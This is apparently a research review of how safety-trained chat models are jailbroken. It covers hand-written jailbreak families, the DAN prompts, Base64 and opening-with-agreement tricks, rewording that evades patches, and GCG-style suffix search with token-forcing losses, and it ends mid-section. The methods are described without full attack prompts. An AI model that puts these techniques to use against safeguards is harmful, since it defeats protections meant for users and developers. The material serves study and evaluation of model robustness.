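# Hand-Written and Automatically Searched Jailbreak Prompts, and Why Searching over Tokens Is Hard

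## Background: safety-trained models, jailbreaks and tokens

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The targets are mostly chat models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which reply to a user's messages. People write some jailbreaks in ordinary language by trial and error. Others come from automated search, in which an algorithm proposes prompts, scores them and keeps the better ones. In mid-2023, hand-written jailbreaks worked much better than those found by search, which mostly failed. Researchers attributed much of the difference to the fact that language models process text as tokens.

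### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model can take in and produce only these tokens. A short common word is often a single token, while a tokeniser might cut "unhelpfully" into "un", "help" and "fully". Vocabularies typically contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives a figure of about 32,000 for models like Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, which much of the early research used.

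Each token has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it inside the model. The model looks up the embedding of each token in the prompt, passes these embeddings through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The arithmetic would work on any vector of the right length, but only about 32,000 vectors in such a Llama model correspond to tokens, and a user who types text cannot supply any others.

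Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the model's output as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), the probability of the next token given the n tokens so far. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, if three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the model will produce that sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

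To write a reply, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks less likely tokens, so ten attempts with one prompt can give ten different replies.

### How safety training produces refusals

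A language model that has only had its first round of training, on huge amounts of internet text, is a poor assistant. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, observe that such a model does not follow instructions, probably because web text contains few pairs of instructions and answers, and that it reproduces the toxicity and profanity of its sources. Developers therefore train it further. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual steps, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example. The developer first fine-tunes the model on a small set of ideal replies. People then compare alternative replies, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If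 the people comparing replies prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the model learns to refuse.

Whether a model refuses a request depends on which opening tokens are more likely. A model trained never to reveal how a film ends might, when asked for the ending, give "Sorry" a probability of 0.97 as the first token of its reply and "Sure" a probability of 0.01. The ending can still be in the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Zou and colleagues describe safety training as an after-the-fact repair of models that are already capable of producing harmful text. Carlini and colleagues found that a model which begins a reply with harmful output goes on producing it without further manipulation, so an attacker who can make a compliant opening likely often needs to do little more.

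Chat software also makes attacks harder by wrapping each message in special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Users control the text of their own messages but not the markers, so they cannot choose the last tokens before the model's reply. Carlini and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers assumed that attackers could control those tokens, which makes an attack much easier.

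### Jailbreaks and neighbouring terms

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and get the system to provide what it would normally refuse.

In prompt injection, unlike jailbreaking, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party who plants text in material that the model will read. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that reads its user's emails, where a hostile message makes it send the user's mail to someone else. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, but NIST also applies the term to some attacks by users and calls the email case *indirect* prompt injection.

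Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute exact probabilities and gradients (the direction and rate at which a score changes when the embeddings change slightly). With black-box access, they see only the model's outputs. Anyone can get white-box access to a model released for download, but outsiders have only black-box access to the big commercial chatbots.

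A universal prompt is one attack text that works for many different requests. A prompt transfers if it was found on one model and also works on another. Transfer makes white-box search important in practice, because an attacker can search on a downloaded model and then try the result on a commercial one.

### How researchers judge success

Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases that a judge counts as successes. The judge may be a word list, a person or another model.

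The simplest method scans the reply for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and records a success if it finds none. *JailbreakEval* (2024) ranked this second among the methods then in use and noted that each study had its own list of phrases. A refusal that uses none of the listed phrases counts as a success.

A stricter test requires the model to output an exact string. AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built, includes both kinds of test. The strict one uses 500 harmful strings, each 3 to 44 tokens long. The other uses 500 instructions and counts any reasonable attempt to follow one as a success, which a human may have to judge. The same attack can score very differently on the two. On the small open model Vicuna-7B, the older search algorithm AutoPrompt scored 25% on the strings and 95% on the instructions.

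When the test for success is looser than matching an exact string, researchers use human readers or, much more cheaply, a language model with grading instructions. Several checks of these model judges look reassuring. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), three experts labelled 100 replies with 95% agreement, and GPT-4 reached 88%. *GuidedBench* (2025) had two experts label 700 cases. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and three language models agreed with them 88.5% to 97.1% of the time.

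In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common judges over the same 1,040 replies, which two Llama models had given to prompts from one search algorithm. All eight judges rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10, so they agreed unanimously on 89%. But the remaining 112 replies contained 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had marked as successes. Judges can therefore agree on most replies and still disagree seriously about the few that make up the success rate. The only annotator was the paper's first author, so the human labels are a reference point rather than ground truth.

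Some of the disagreement came from errors, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different views of what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. Phrase matching counts this response as a successful attack, but a person may well consider it harmless. Few studies say how they judge such cases. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

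Many replies are neither refusals nor full answers. Maple and colleagues describe some that open with a disclaimer and then help anyway, and others that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful. Their benchmark gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it makes the act easier to carry out.

### Why rates from different studies do not compare

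Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because "success" has at least three meanings in the literature: the model did not explicitly refuse, it made a substantive attempt, or it fulfilled the harmful purpose. The models also differ, and a newer one may resist an attack that worked on its predecessor.

Even when researchers share a definition of a successful jailbreak, the success rate they report depends on how they measure it. In *MultiBreak* (2026), success rates for the same target models differed by about 30% between two recent model judges. Wan and colleagues took one judge's scores on a five-point scale and got a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s. *HarmBench* (2024) found that the rate also changes drastically with how long a reply researchers let the model generate, and that earlier work had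 not standardised this length.

The number of tries can matter more than any of this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search algorithm from the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues. Huang's method drew 392 replies to each request, under 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG got a single reply. If one reply succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent replies succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works one time in a hundred will therefore work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature,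 and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. Some of the requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

A judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Suppose two attacks each succeed half the time. If the judge catches 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first attack, it will report a 60% success rate. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second, it will report 46%, even though it is right 80% of the time in both cases. This matters when comparing human-written prompts with searched ones, because searched prompts are often gibberish. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish may lead a model to produce confused replies that common judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the measured success of search algorithms. They did not measure the size of this effect, if any. The safest comparisons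 are those in which one team runs both kinds of prompt on the same models, with the same requests, number of tries and judge, and then checks the judge's accuracy on each kind separately.

### Two claims from 2023

At the start of their July 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues wrote that hand-written jailbreaks worked but had "required significant human ingenuity" and were "brittle in practice", while automated search had achieved "limited success". They attributed this limited success largely to the fact that language models take in discrete tokens. An attacker can change the pixel values in an image by tiny amounts, but there are no intermediate values between one token and the next. According to Zou and colleagues, this limits the attacker's options and also seems to make the search computationally hard.

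Both judgements reflect when they were made, and the one on search had good support at the time. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reported that the best existing text attacks were too weak to break safety-trained chat models reliably, and that they failed even when the researchers knew a successful prompt existed. Attackers could easily break models that also accepted images by altering the image. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better search methods would break text-only models too.

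The judgement on hand-written prompts rested on less evidence. In their tests on commercial models, Zou and colleagues sometimes combined a searched suffix with rewording or a word game devised by hand. The only hand-written technique they measured without a searched suffix was an instruction to begin the reply with agreement, which raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 8.0% to 13.1%. That is a poor result, but it covers only one simple trick and doesn't measure how well the best hand-written prompts could do.

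GCG, the algorithm introduced in the same paper, gives another reason to doubt the explanation from discreteness. It searched over the same discrete tokens as its predecessors and did far better, so discreteness alone cannot explain their failure. Weak algorithms or a poorly chosen objective could account for part of the lag. In 2023, nobody knew whether hand-written jailbreaks would still work better than automatically searched ones once the algorithms improved.

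## How people write jailbreaks by hand, and why these work

A person attacking a chat model has little information about it except its replies. The attacker sends a request, reads the refusal, guesses the reason for it, rewrites the request so that the reason no longer applies, and tries again. Suppose a model is trained never to reveal how a film ends, and its refusal mentions spoiling the film. The attacker might then write as someone who has seen the film. If the next reply recounts the plot but stops before the last scene, the approach has partly worked, and the attacker can build on it instead of starting again.

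Real attempts are messier than this. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They included research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Most kept no orderly record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. They also borrowed from each other on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and often started from a prompt that had worked for someone else. The researchers recruited people who were prominent in these public discussions, so the interviews may not describe attackers who keep their methods to themselves.

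For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) commissioned experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each had up to 30 minutes per harmful request and only black-box access, through an ordinary chat window. If the first attacker got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch. The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of more than five per conversation.

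### The main families

Most hand-written jailbreaks belong to one or more of four broad families. In role-play, the attacker gives the model a character or a fictional world in which the forbidden answer would fit. In reframing, the attacker keeps the request recognisable but changes its apparent purpose, for example to research or humour, or asks for the answer in an unusual format. In obfuscation, the attacker disguises the wording, perhaps with a code, a rarely used language or substitutes for sensitive words. In a gradual conversation, the attacker spreads the request over several messages that each look harmless.

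Researchers classify these differently, partly because they collect different material. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 prompts from forums and websites into five categories: disguised intent, role-play, structured responses, simulation of another AI system, and hybrids. Two coders applied the scheme with close agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 1 is perfect). The scheme has no separate category for obfuscation or gradual conversation, but the researchers included only prompts that read as natural, meaningful text, and they collected prompts rather than conversations. Li and colleagues' list of seven tactics includes both. Their red teamers could talk to the model for as many turns as time allowed, and about 92% of the successful attacks on requests from the HarmBench benchmark took more than one turn.

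### Two explanations for why they work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is the most influential account of why safety training fails. It proposes two causes, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims rarely conflict in normal use, but an attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by continuing the text implausibly or disobeying an instruction. A simple example is the instruction to begin with agreement, which Zou and colleagues also tried. The instruction looks harmless by itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has opened with agreement, a refusal would be an odd continuation, because few texts on the web agree to something and then decline in the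 next sentence. Another technique sets rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. Following these rules makes the tokens that normally open a refusal less likely, so a compliant opening can take their place.

Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, it has roughly this form:

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (log-probability of ordinary text)

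The reward reflects people's preferences, including for refusals of harmful requests. The other two terms, whose weights β and γ the developer chooses, keep the model close to what it was before. Suppose a change would make refusals more reliable in strange contexts and raise the reward by 0.2, but lower the other two terms by a total of 0.3. Training would then favour leaving the model as it was. Wei and colleagues argue that the same trade-off would apply to a larger model trained in the same way.

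Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than the first stage of training. A model can therefore learn to understand a request in some unusual form without learning to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it from the web, but safety training probably includes few requests written in it. If this explanation is right, some jailbreaks should start to work only when a model becomes capable enough to understand them.

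### The experiment in *Jailbroken*

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on three models that were current in spring 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' red-teaming work, so the developers had probably trained against similar ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero, read every reply, and classed it as a refusal, an answer on the topic, or unclear. An answer counted as a success even if it was inaccurate or of little use.

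| Method | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Control: instruction to open with a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Control: the same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Most successful role-play prompt from a sharing site | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of several techniques | 94% | 81% |
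| At least one of 28 attacks succeeds | 100% | 100% |

The controls support the idea of competing objectives, since the same kind of instruction succeeded much less often when its content no longer discouraged refusal. However, the sample is small, so each request accounts for about three percentage points. On GPT-4, the instruction to open with agreement succeeded seven times and the instruction to open with a greeting succeeded twice, and neither worked on Claude. The evidence for the rules against refusal wording is stronger. They succeeded eight times on GPT-4 and five times on Claude, while their control never succeeded on either model.

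On GPT-4 and Claude, most of the simple techniques succeeded on fewer than half of the requests, while the best combinations did far better. To check that their attacks did not work only on the original 32 requests, Wei and colleagues tested the best three on another 317, which GPT-4 had generated and they had not looked at beforehand. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The 100% in the last row of the table is not comparable with these figures, because there a request counts as a success if any of 28 tries works.

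The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the prediction about capability. Base64 succeeded on only 3% of requests, and 91% of the replies were unclear, mostly because the model could not read the encoded text. The role-play prompt scored 97% on this weaker model, compared with 75% on GPT-4. Moving to GPT-4 therefore made the role-play attack less effective but the Base64 attack more effective.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern when it tested 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that providers' policies prohibit. One attack, a combination from *Jailbroken* that included Base64, succeeded on 74% of the questions with GPT-4 and 78% with DeepSeek-V3, the two most capable models in the study, but on only 13% with the small model Vicuna. Many of the questions were mild, and the models often answered them without any jailbreak. GPT-4 answered 38%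 of the 160 questions this way, DeepSeek-V3 49% and Vicuna 52%. The attack therefore raised the rate by 36 points on GPT-4 and 29 points on DeepSeek-V3, but lowered it by 39 points on Vicuna.

All of this evidence is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the commercial models' weights or training data, so they could test their explanations' predictions but not observe the causes. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called the two causes a hypothesis and said the specific reasons for failure were not well understood. The explanations also overlap. An elaborate role-play prompt gives the model detailed instructions to follow, but it may also be unlike anything in the safety training, and a success rate cannot show which mattered more.

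### Jailbreaks collected online

Wei and colleagues designed most of their attacks from a theory, but the people who shared jailbreaks online were mostly amateurs. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. About 9% of these (1,405) were jailbreaks, identified mainly by the labels that the sites' users had given them. They came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. But the users of 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 over 250 days.

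The study takes its name from DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character that early jailbreaks told ChatGPT to play. The first DAN prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. To trace such variants, Shen and colleagues sorted prompts that differed by relatively few edits into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts and circulated for 42 days on average. The larger groups lasted 208 days on average and spread through 24 accounts. These figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt, not necessarily how long it worked. The basic DAN group stopped spreading after October 2023, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI's repeated patches were the reason.

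The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They grew longer over the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models. There is no good evidence that the extra length helped. Across the prompts the researchers tested, the correlation between length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

For that test they took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions, repeating each combination five times. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Without any jailbreak the model answered 41% of the questions, largely because the set included topics such as political lobbying, where it nearly always complied. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity, where the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7%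 with the average prompt and 100% with the most successful. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

### How much work it takes

Zou and colleagues wrote that hand-written jailbreaks required great ingenuity. Yu and colleagues also say that designing one often takes substantial creativity and manual effort, but when they asked 92 people with varied backgrounds to try, even inexperienced participants often succeeded. According to Inie and colleagues' summary of that study, participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

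A single attack does not usually take long. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed estimated between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Li and colleagues' professionals, who attacked models with added defences, averaged between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes per success, depending on the defence. Those averages exclude failures, and a 30-minute limit kept them low. The same team also attacked a model from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red teamers lacked the technical background and struggled to succeed within half an hour, so the researchers lifted the limit. They ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions. The average success still took only 20.5 minutes, so most of those hours must have gone into attempts the average leaves out.

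The effort of writing jailbreaks by hand is a much bigger drawback for large-scale testing than for attacks. An attacker with one request needs only one success, and may find a ready-made prompt that works for hundreds of requests. A developer who wants to test a model on thousands of requests must pay for each hour of work, and hiring more people does not necessarily bring more variety. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of red teaming, that crowdsourced attacks can end up following the same few templates.

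### What developers can patch

The claim that hand-written jailbreaks are brittle has better support, at least for widely shared prompts. Shen and colleagues ran their 55 prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. Over the same period, the share of questions that the model answered without a jailbreak stayed at about 41%, so OpenAI had apparently not made the model stricter about the questions themselves. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, when they came after the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak text.

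Other models behaved similarly. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request when Wei and colleagues placed it inside popular role-play prompts. Chu and colleagues tried three of the most popular templates from a sharing site on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The templates succeeded on between 0% and 2% of questions, although both models answered 39% of the same questions when asked directly.

This kind of patch protects against a particular text and close variants of it. Shen and colleagues used software to reword the prompts that the November version blocked, and the average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to outperform the original prompt. The patch also missed less popular prompts, and three from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the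 time without rewording.

Chu and colleagues ran the same attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. On GPT-3.5, the hand-written templates lost most of their effect in mid-February, when OpenAI switched the service to a newer version. On GPT-4, which stayed on one version throughout, success rates barely changed. A new version could suddenly disable the prompts, but they did not become less effective while the model stayed the same. A fix by one developer also did not protect other developers' models. One role-play template that was already popular in April 2023 succeeded on all 160 questions with DeepSeek-V3, which came out more than a year later.

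A person who writes a fresh attack for each request gives the developer no fixed text to block. Purpura and colleagues judge that single-turn attacks have generally become less effective as safety training has improved. Li and colleagues' red teamers succeeded mostly through longer conversations, which is consistent with that. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model withstands one at a time can still succeed in combination, as they did in *Jailbroken*. How far this holds for the strongest current models is less certain. The newest model in Chu and colleagues' tests was DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and its failures are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

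### What a person can do that a token search cannot

A human attacker can learn more from a refusal than a typical token search can use. The search reduces the model's response to one number, usually the negative log-probability of a compliant opening, called the token-forcing loss. If the film model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, whether the refusal mentions spoilers, mentions copyright, or shows that the model misunderstood the question. A person can read the refusal to see which of these happened and change the prompt accordingly.

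People can also change the whole text at once. Turning a request into a scene from a story may replace several hundred tokens, and the new ones work only because they fit together. A search that swaps one token at a time would have to pass through mixtures of the old and new text, many of which would make no sense and might do worse than either. If it accepted only improvements, it would then never reach the new text. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed compared the manual work to gradient descent and spoke of not getting stuck in "local maxima", points from which every small change makes things worse. A person who is stuck can drop the approach and try a new idea. Some search algorithms get part of this benefit by starting from a prompt that a person has written.

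But the person misses small improvements. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.01. The loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, but at temperature zero the film model still opens with "Sorry", and someone reading the reply may see no difference. A search with access to the probabilities can keep that change and look for the next one.

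## The search problem and why discrete tokens make it hard

To calculate the token-forcing loss, a search program needs a target prefix, such as "Sure, here is how the film ends". The loss measures how unlikely the model is to open its reply with those words:

L(x) = −log p(target prefix | x)

Here x is the whole prompt, and the search is meant to minimize L(x). Since the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the loss has one term for each token of the prefix. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prefix has four tokens and the film model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The terms are then 4.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is 5.0. Almost all of the loss comes from the first token, because a model that has begun to agree will usually continue.

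Zou and colleagues search only over an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens after the request. To find a universal suffix, their program adds up the losses for several requests. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) treat this as one case of the wider problem of finding a short text that minimises some loss. Other cases include fooling a text classifier and recovering the prompt used to generate a picture.

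### Why the search forces an opening

Carlini and colleagues explain why it is impractical for an attacker to score the harm in the reply, even though a harmful answer is the goal. A harm score needs a complete reply, and the model produces one token per run, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Computing a gradient means working backwards through all of them. A target prefix is fixed in advance, so a single run gives the probabilities of all its tokens. A harm score would also stay at zero until the model stopped refusing, so it would not register small improvements.

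The search could instead target a complete harmful answer. Zou and colleagues rejected this because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign higher probability to others than to the one the searcher picked. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it can't serve as the target for a universal suffix. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *TAO-Attack* that attackers don't normally know the answer beforehand.

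A very short target, such as "Sure", causes a different problem because the search may find a suffix that changes the subject. For example, a suffix with instructions for the film model to forget the question and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely without revealing the ending. Zou and colleagues therefore use a target in which the model agrees and then repeats the request.

Even with a good target, a low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak. Xu and colleagues describe models that produce the target prefix but refuse in the next sentence, and others that begin to present something dangerous but then give a harmless version. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the standard affirmative prefix limits how well searches perform.

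### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Forcing an opening works well because safety training mostly changes how replies begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with their versions from before safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

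The researchers then made the versions without safety training begin their replies with phrases like these. Llama gave harmful replies to between 2.1% and 16.4% of the requests, depending on the phrase, down from 68.6% without one. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that a reply that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look much safer just by making a few opening words more likely.

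To check whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers and compared their next-token predictions at every position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two predictions match. If the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.97, the untrained one gives it 0.10, and all other tokens count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.10) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.90), or about 2.1. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers began the trained models' replies with longer and longer portions of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

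Part of the cause is that people who write example replies for training rarely begin with harmful text and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely penalises what would follow one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) also points to the penalty for differing from the earlier model, which favours changing only a few tokens.

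Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical explanation. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push that raises the score of a correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If "Sorry" starts at 0.05, the push is 0.95, but if a later word of the refusal is already at 0.99, the push is only 0.01. They prove that when the model, before fine-tuning, gives the later tokens probabilities close to 1, those positions contribute almost nothing to what it learns. This is an extreme version of what happens in practice. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum.

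Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by training a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This often made the model more resistant to common attacks, including searched suffixes. This result is better evidence of a causal link than the divergence measurements alone.

Safety training is shallow mainly in its effect on what models do, since they can still recognise harmful text much later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state carries a signal of harmfulness that grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, although the signal is clear only at certain tokens, such as those that mark the start of the model's turn. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply that opens with a long refusal can still turn harmful later, so protecting the opening is not enough. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training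 of current models as shallow. It reports an alternative in which the model first writes an assessment of the request, and the effect of training is spread across that assessment. If developers adopt designs like this, forcing an affirmative opening should become less useful to attackers.

### How many suffixes there are

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than 10⁷³ years to test them all.

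A program can instead improve one suffix step by step. From any starting point, there are about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to change a single token, and finding the exact loss of each takes one run of the model. At 1,000 runs per second, testing them all would take almost 11 minutes. Improving one suffix over 500 such steps would take nearly four days.

A suffix also holds much less information than an image. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 20-token suffix holds about 300 bits. A 224 by 224 colour image, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, holds about 1.2 million bits, or about 4,000 times as much.

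These figures confirm Zou and colleagues' claim that discrete tokens leave the attacker fewer options, but they do not show that there are too few. Even if only one suffix in 10⁶⁰ worked, 10³⁰ suffixes would still work. The size of the space also does not support their other claim, that searching it is hard. There are vastly more possible images than suffixes, yet images are easier to search because the gradient shows how to change the image without testing the alternatives. Token search is hard because the program gets much poorer guidance about what to try next.

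### How the gradient misleads

A search over images changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current point, but small steps stay near it.

A token search can use the gradient too, but only to forecast what a larger jump will do. Xu and colleagues set out the usual formula. If e is the embedding of the current token and v is the embedding of a candidate, then

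loss with the candidate ≈ current loss + gradient · (v − e)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Working backwards through the model once gives the gradient at every position, so a program can forecast all 640,000 changes very cheaply. However, the new token's embedding may be a long way from the old one, and then the forecast can be badly wrong.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (x, y), and the loss is (x − 1)² + 4y². The current token is at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). The predicted change in the loss is therefore −2 for each unit increase in x, and y has no effect on it.

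| Candidate token | Forecast change | Forecast loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | −6 | −5 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | −4 | −3 | 17 |
| (1, 0.2) | −2 | −1 | 0.16 |

All three forecasts are negative, which is impossible for this loss. More importantly, the ranking is wrong. The token at (3, 0) comes first, but it overshoots the lowest point and quadruples the loss. The only token that reduces the loss, at (1, 0.2), is ranked last.

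If the search could move the vector freely, small steps would work here. For a step to (0.2, 0), the forecast change in loss is −0.4 and the true change is −0.36. More such steps would lead towards (1, 0), where the loss is zero. But no token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest token introduces further errors.

Xu and colleagues point out that the formula mixes up direction and distance. The token at (2, 2) is 45 degrees away from the downhill direction and (1, 0.2) is only 11 degrees away, but (2, 2) ranks higher because it is farther from the current token. Ranking by direction first, as they propose, would move (2, 2) down the list but would not help with (3, 0), which is exactly downhill but too far away. Finding the true loss requires running the model with the new token in place, so programs that use gradients often use the forecasts to choose a shortlist and compute the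 true loss for a sample of those candidates.

### When two tokens must change together

Even a program that knew the exact loss of every single-token change could get stuck. Suppose that a suffix has two positions and that each can hold token A or token B:

| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| AA | 1 |
| AB | 2 |
| BA | 2 |
| BB | 0 |

The search starts at AA. Changing either token alone raises the loss to 2, so a program that accepts only improvements stays at AA and never finds BB.

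The program could test pairs of changes instead. With 20 positions there are 190 pairs, and each pair can hold about a billion combinations of tokens, which makes about 195 billion candidates. At 1,000 runs per second, a single step would take about six years. The program could try to escape the trap with fewer runs by occasionally accepting a worse suffix, keeping several suffixes at once, or starting again from a different one. These methods still use up runs, and none is guaranteed to work.

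Gradient descent on an image can also get stuck, but it adjusts all 150,528 colour values at every step, so it does not have to find an improvement by changing only a few of them.

### When tokens do not survive conversion to text

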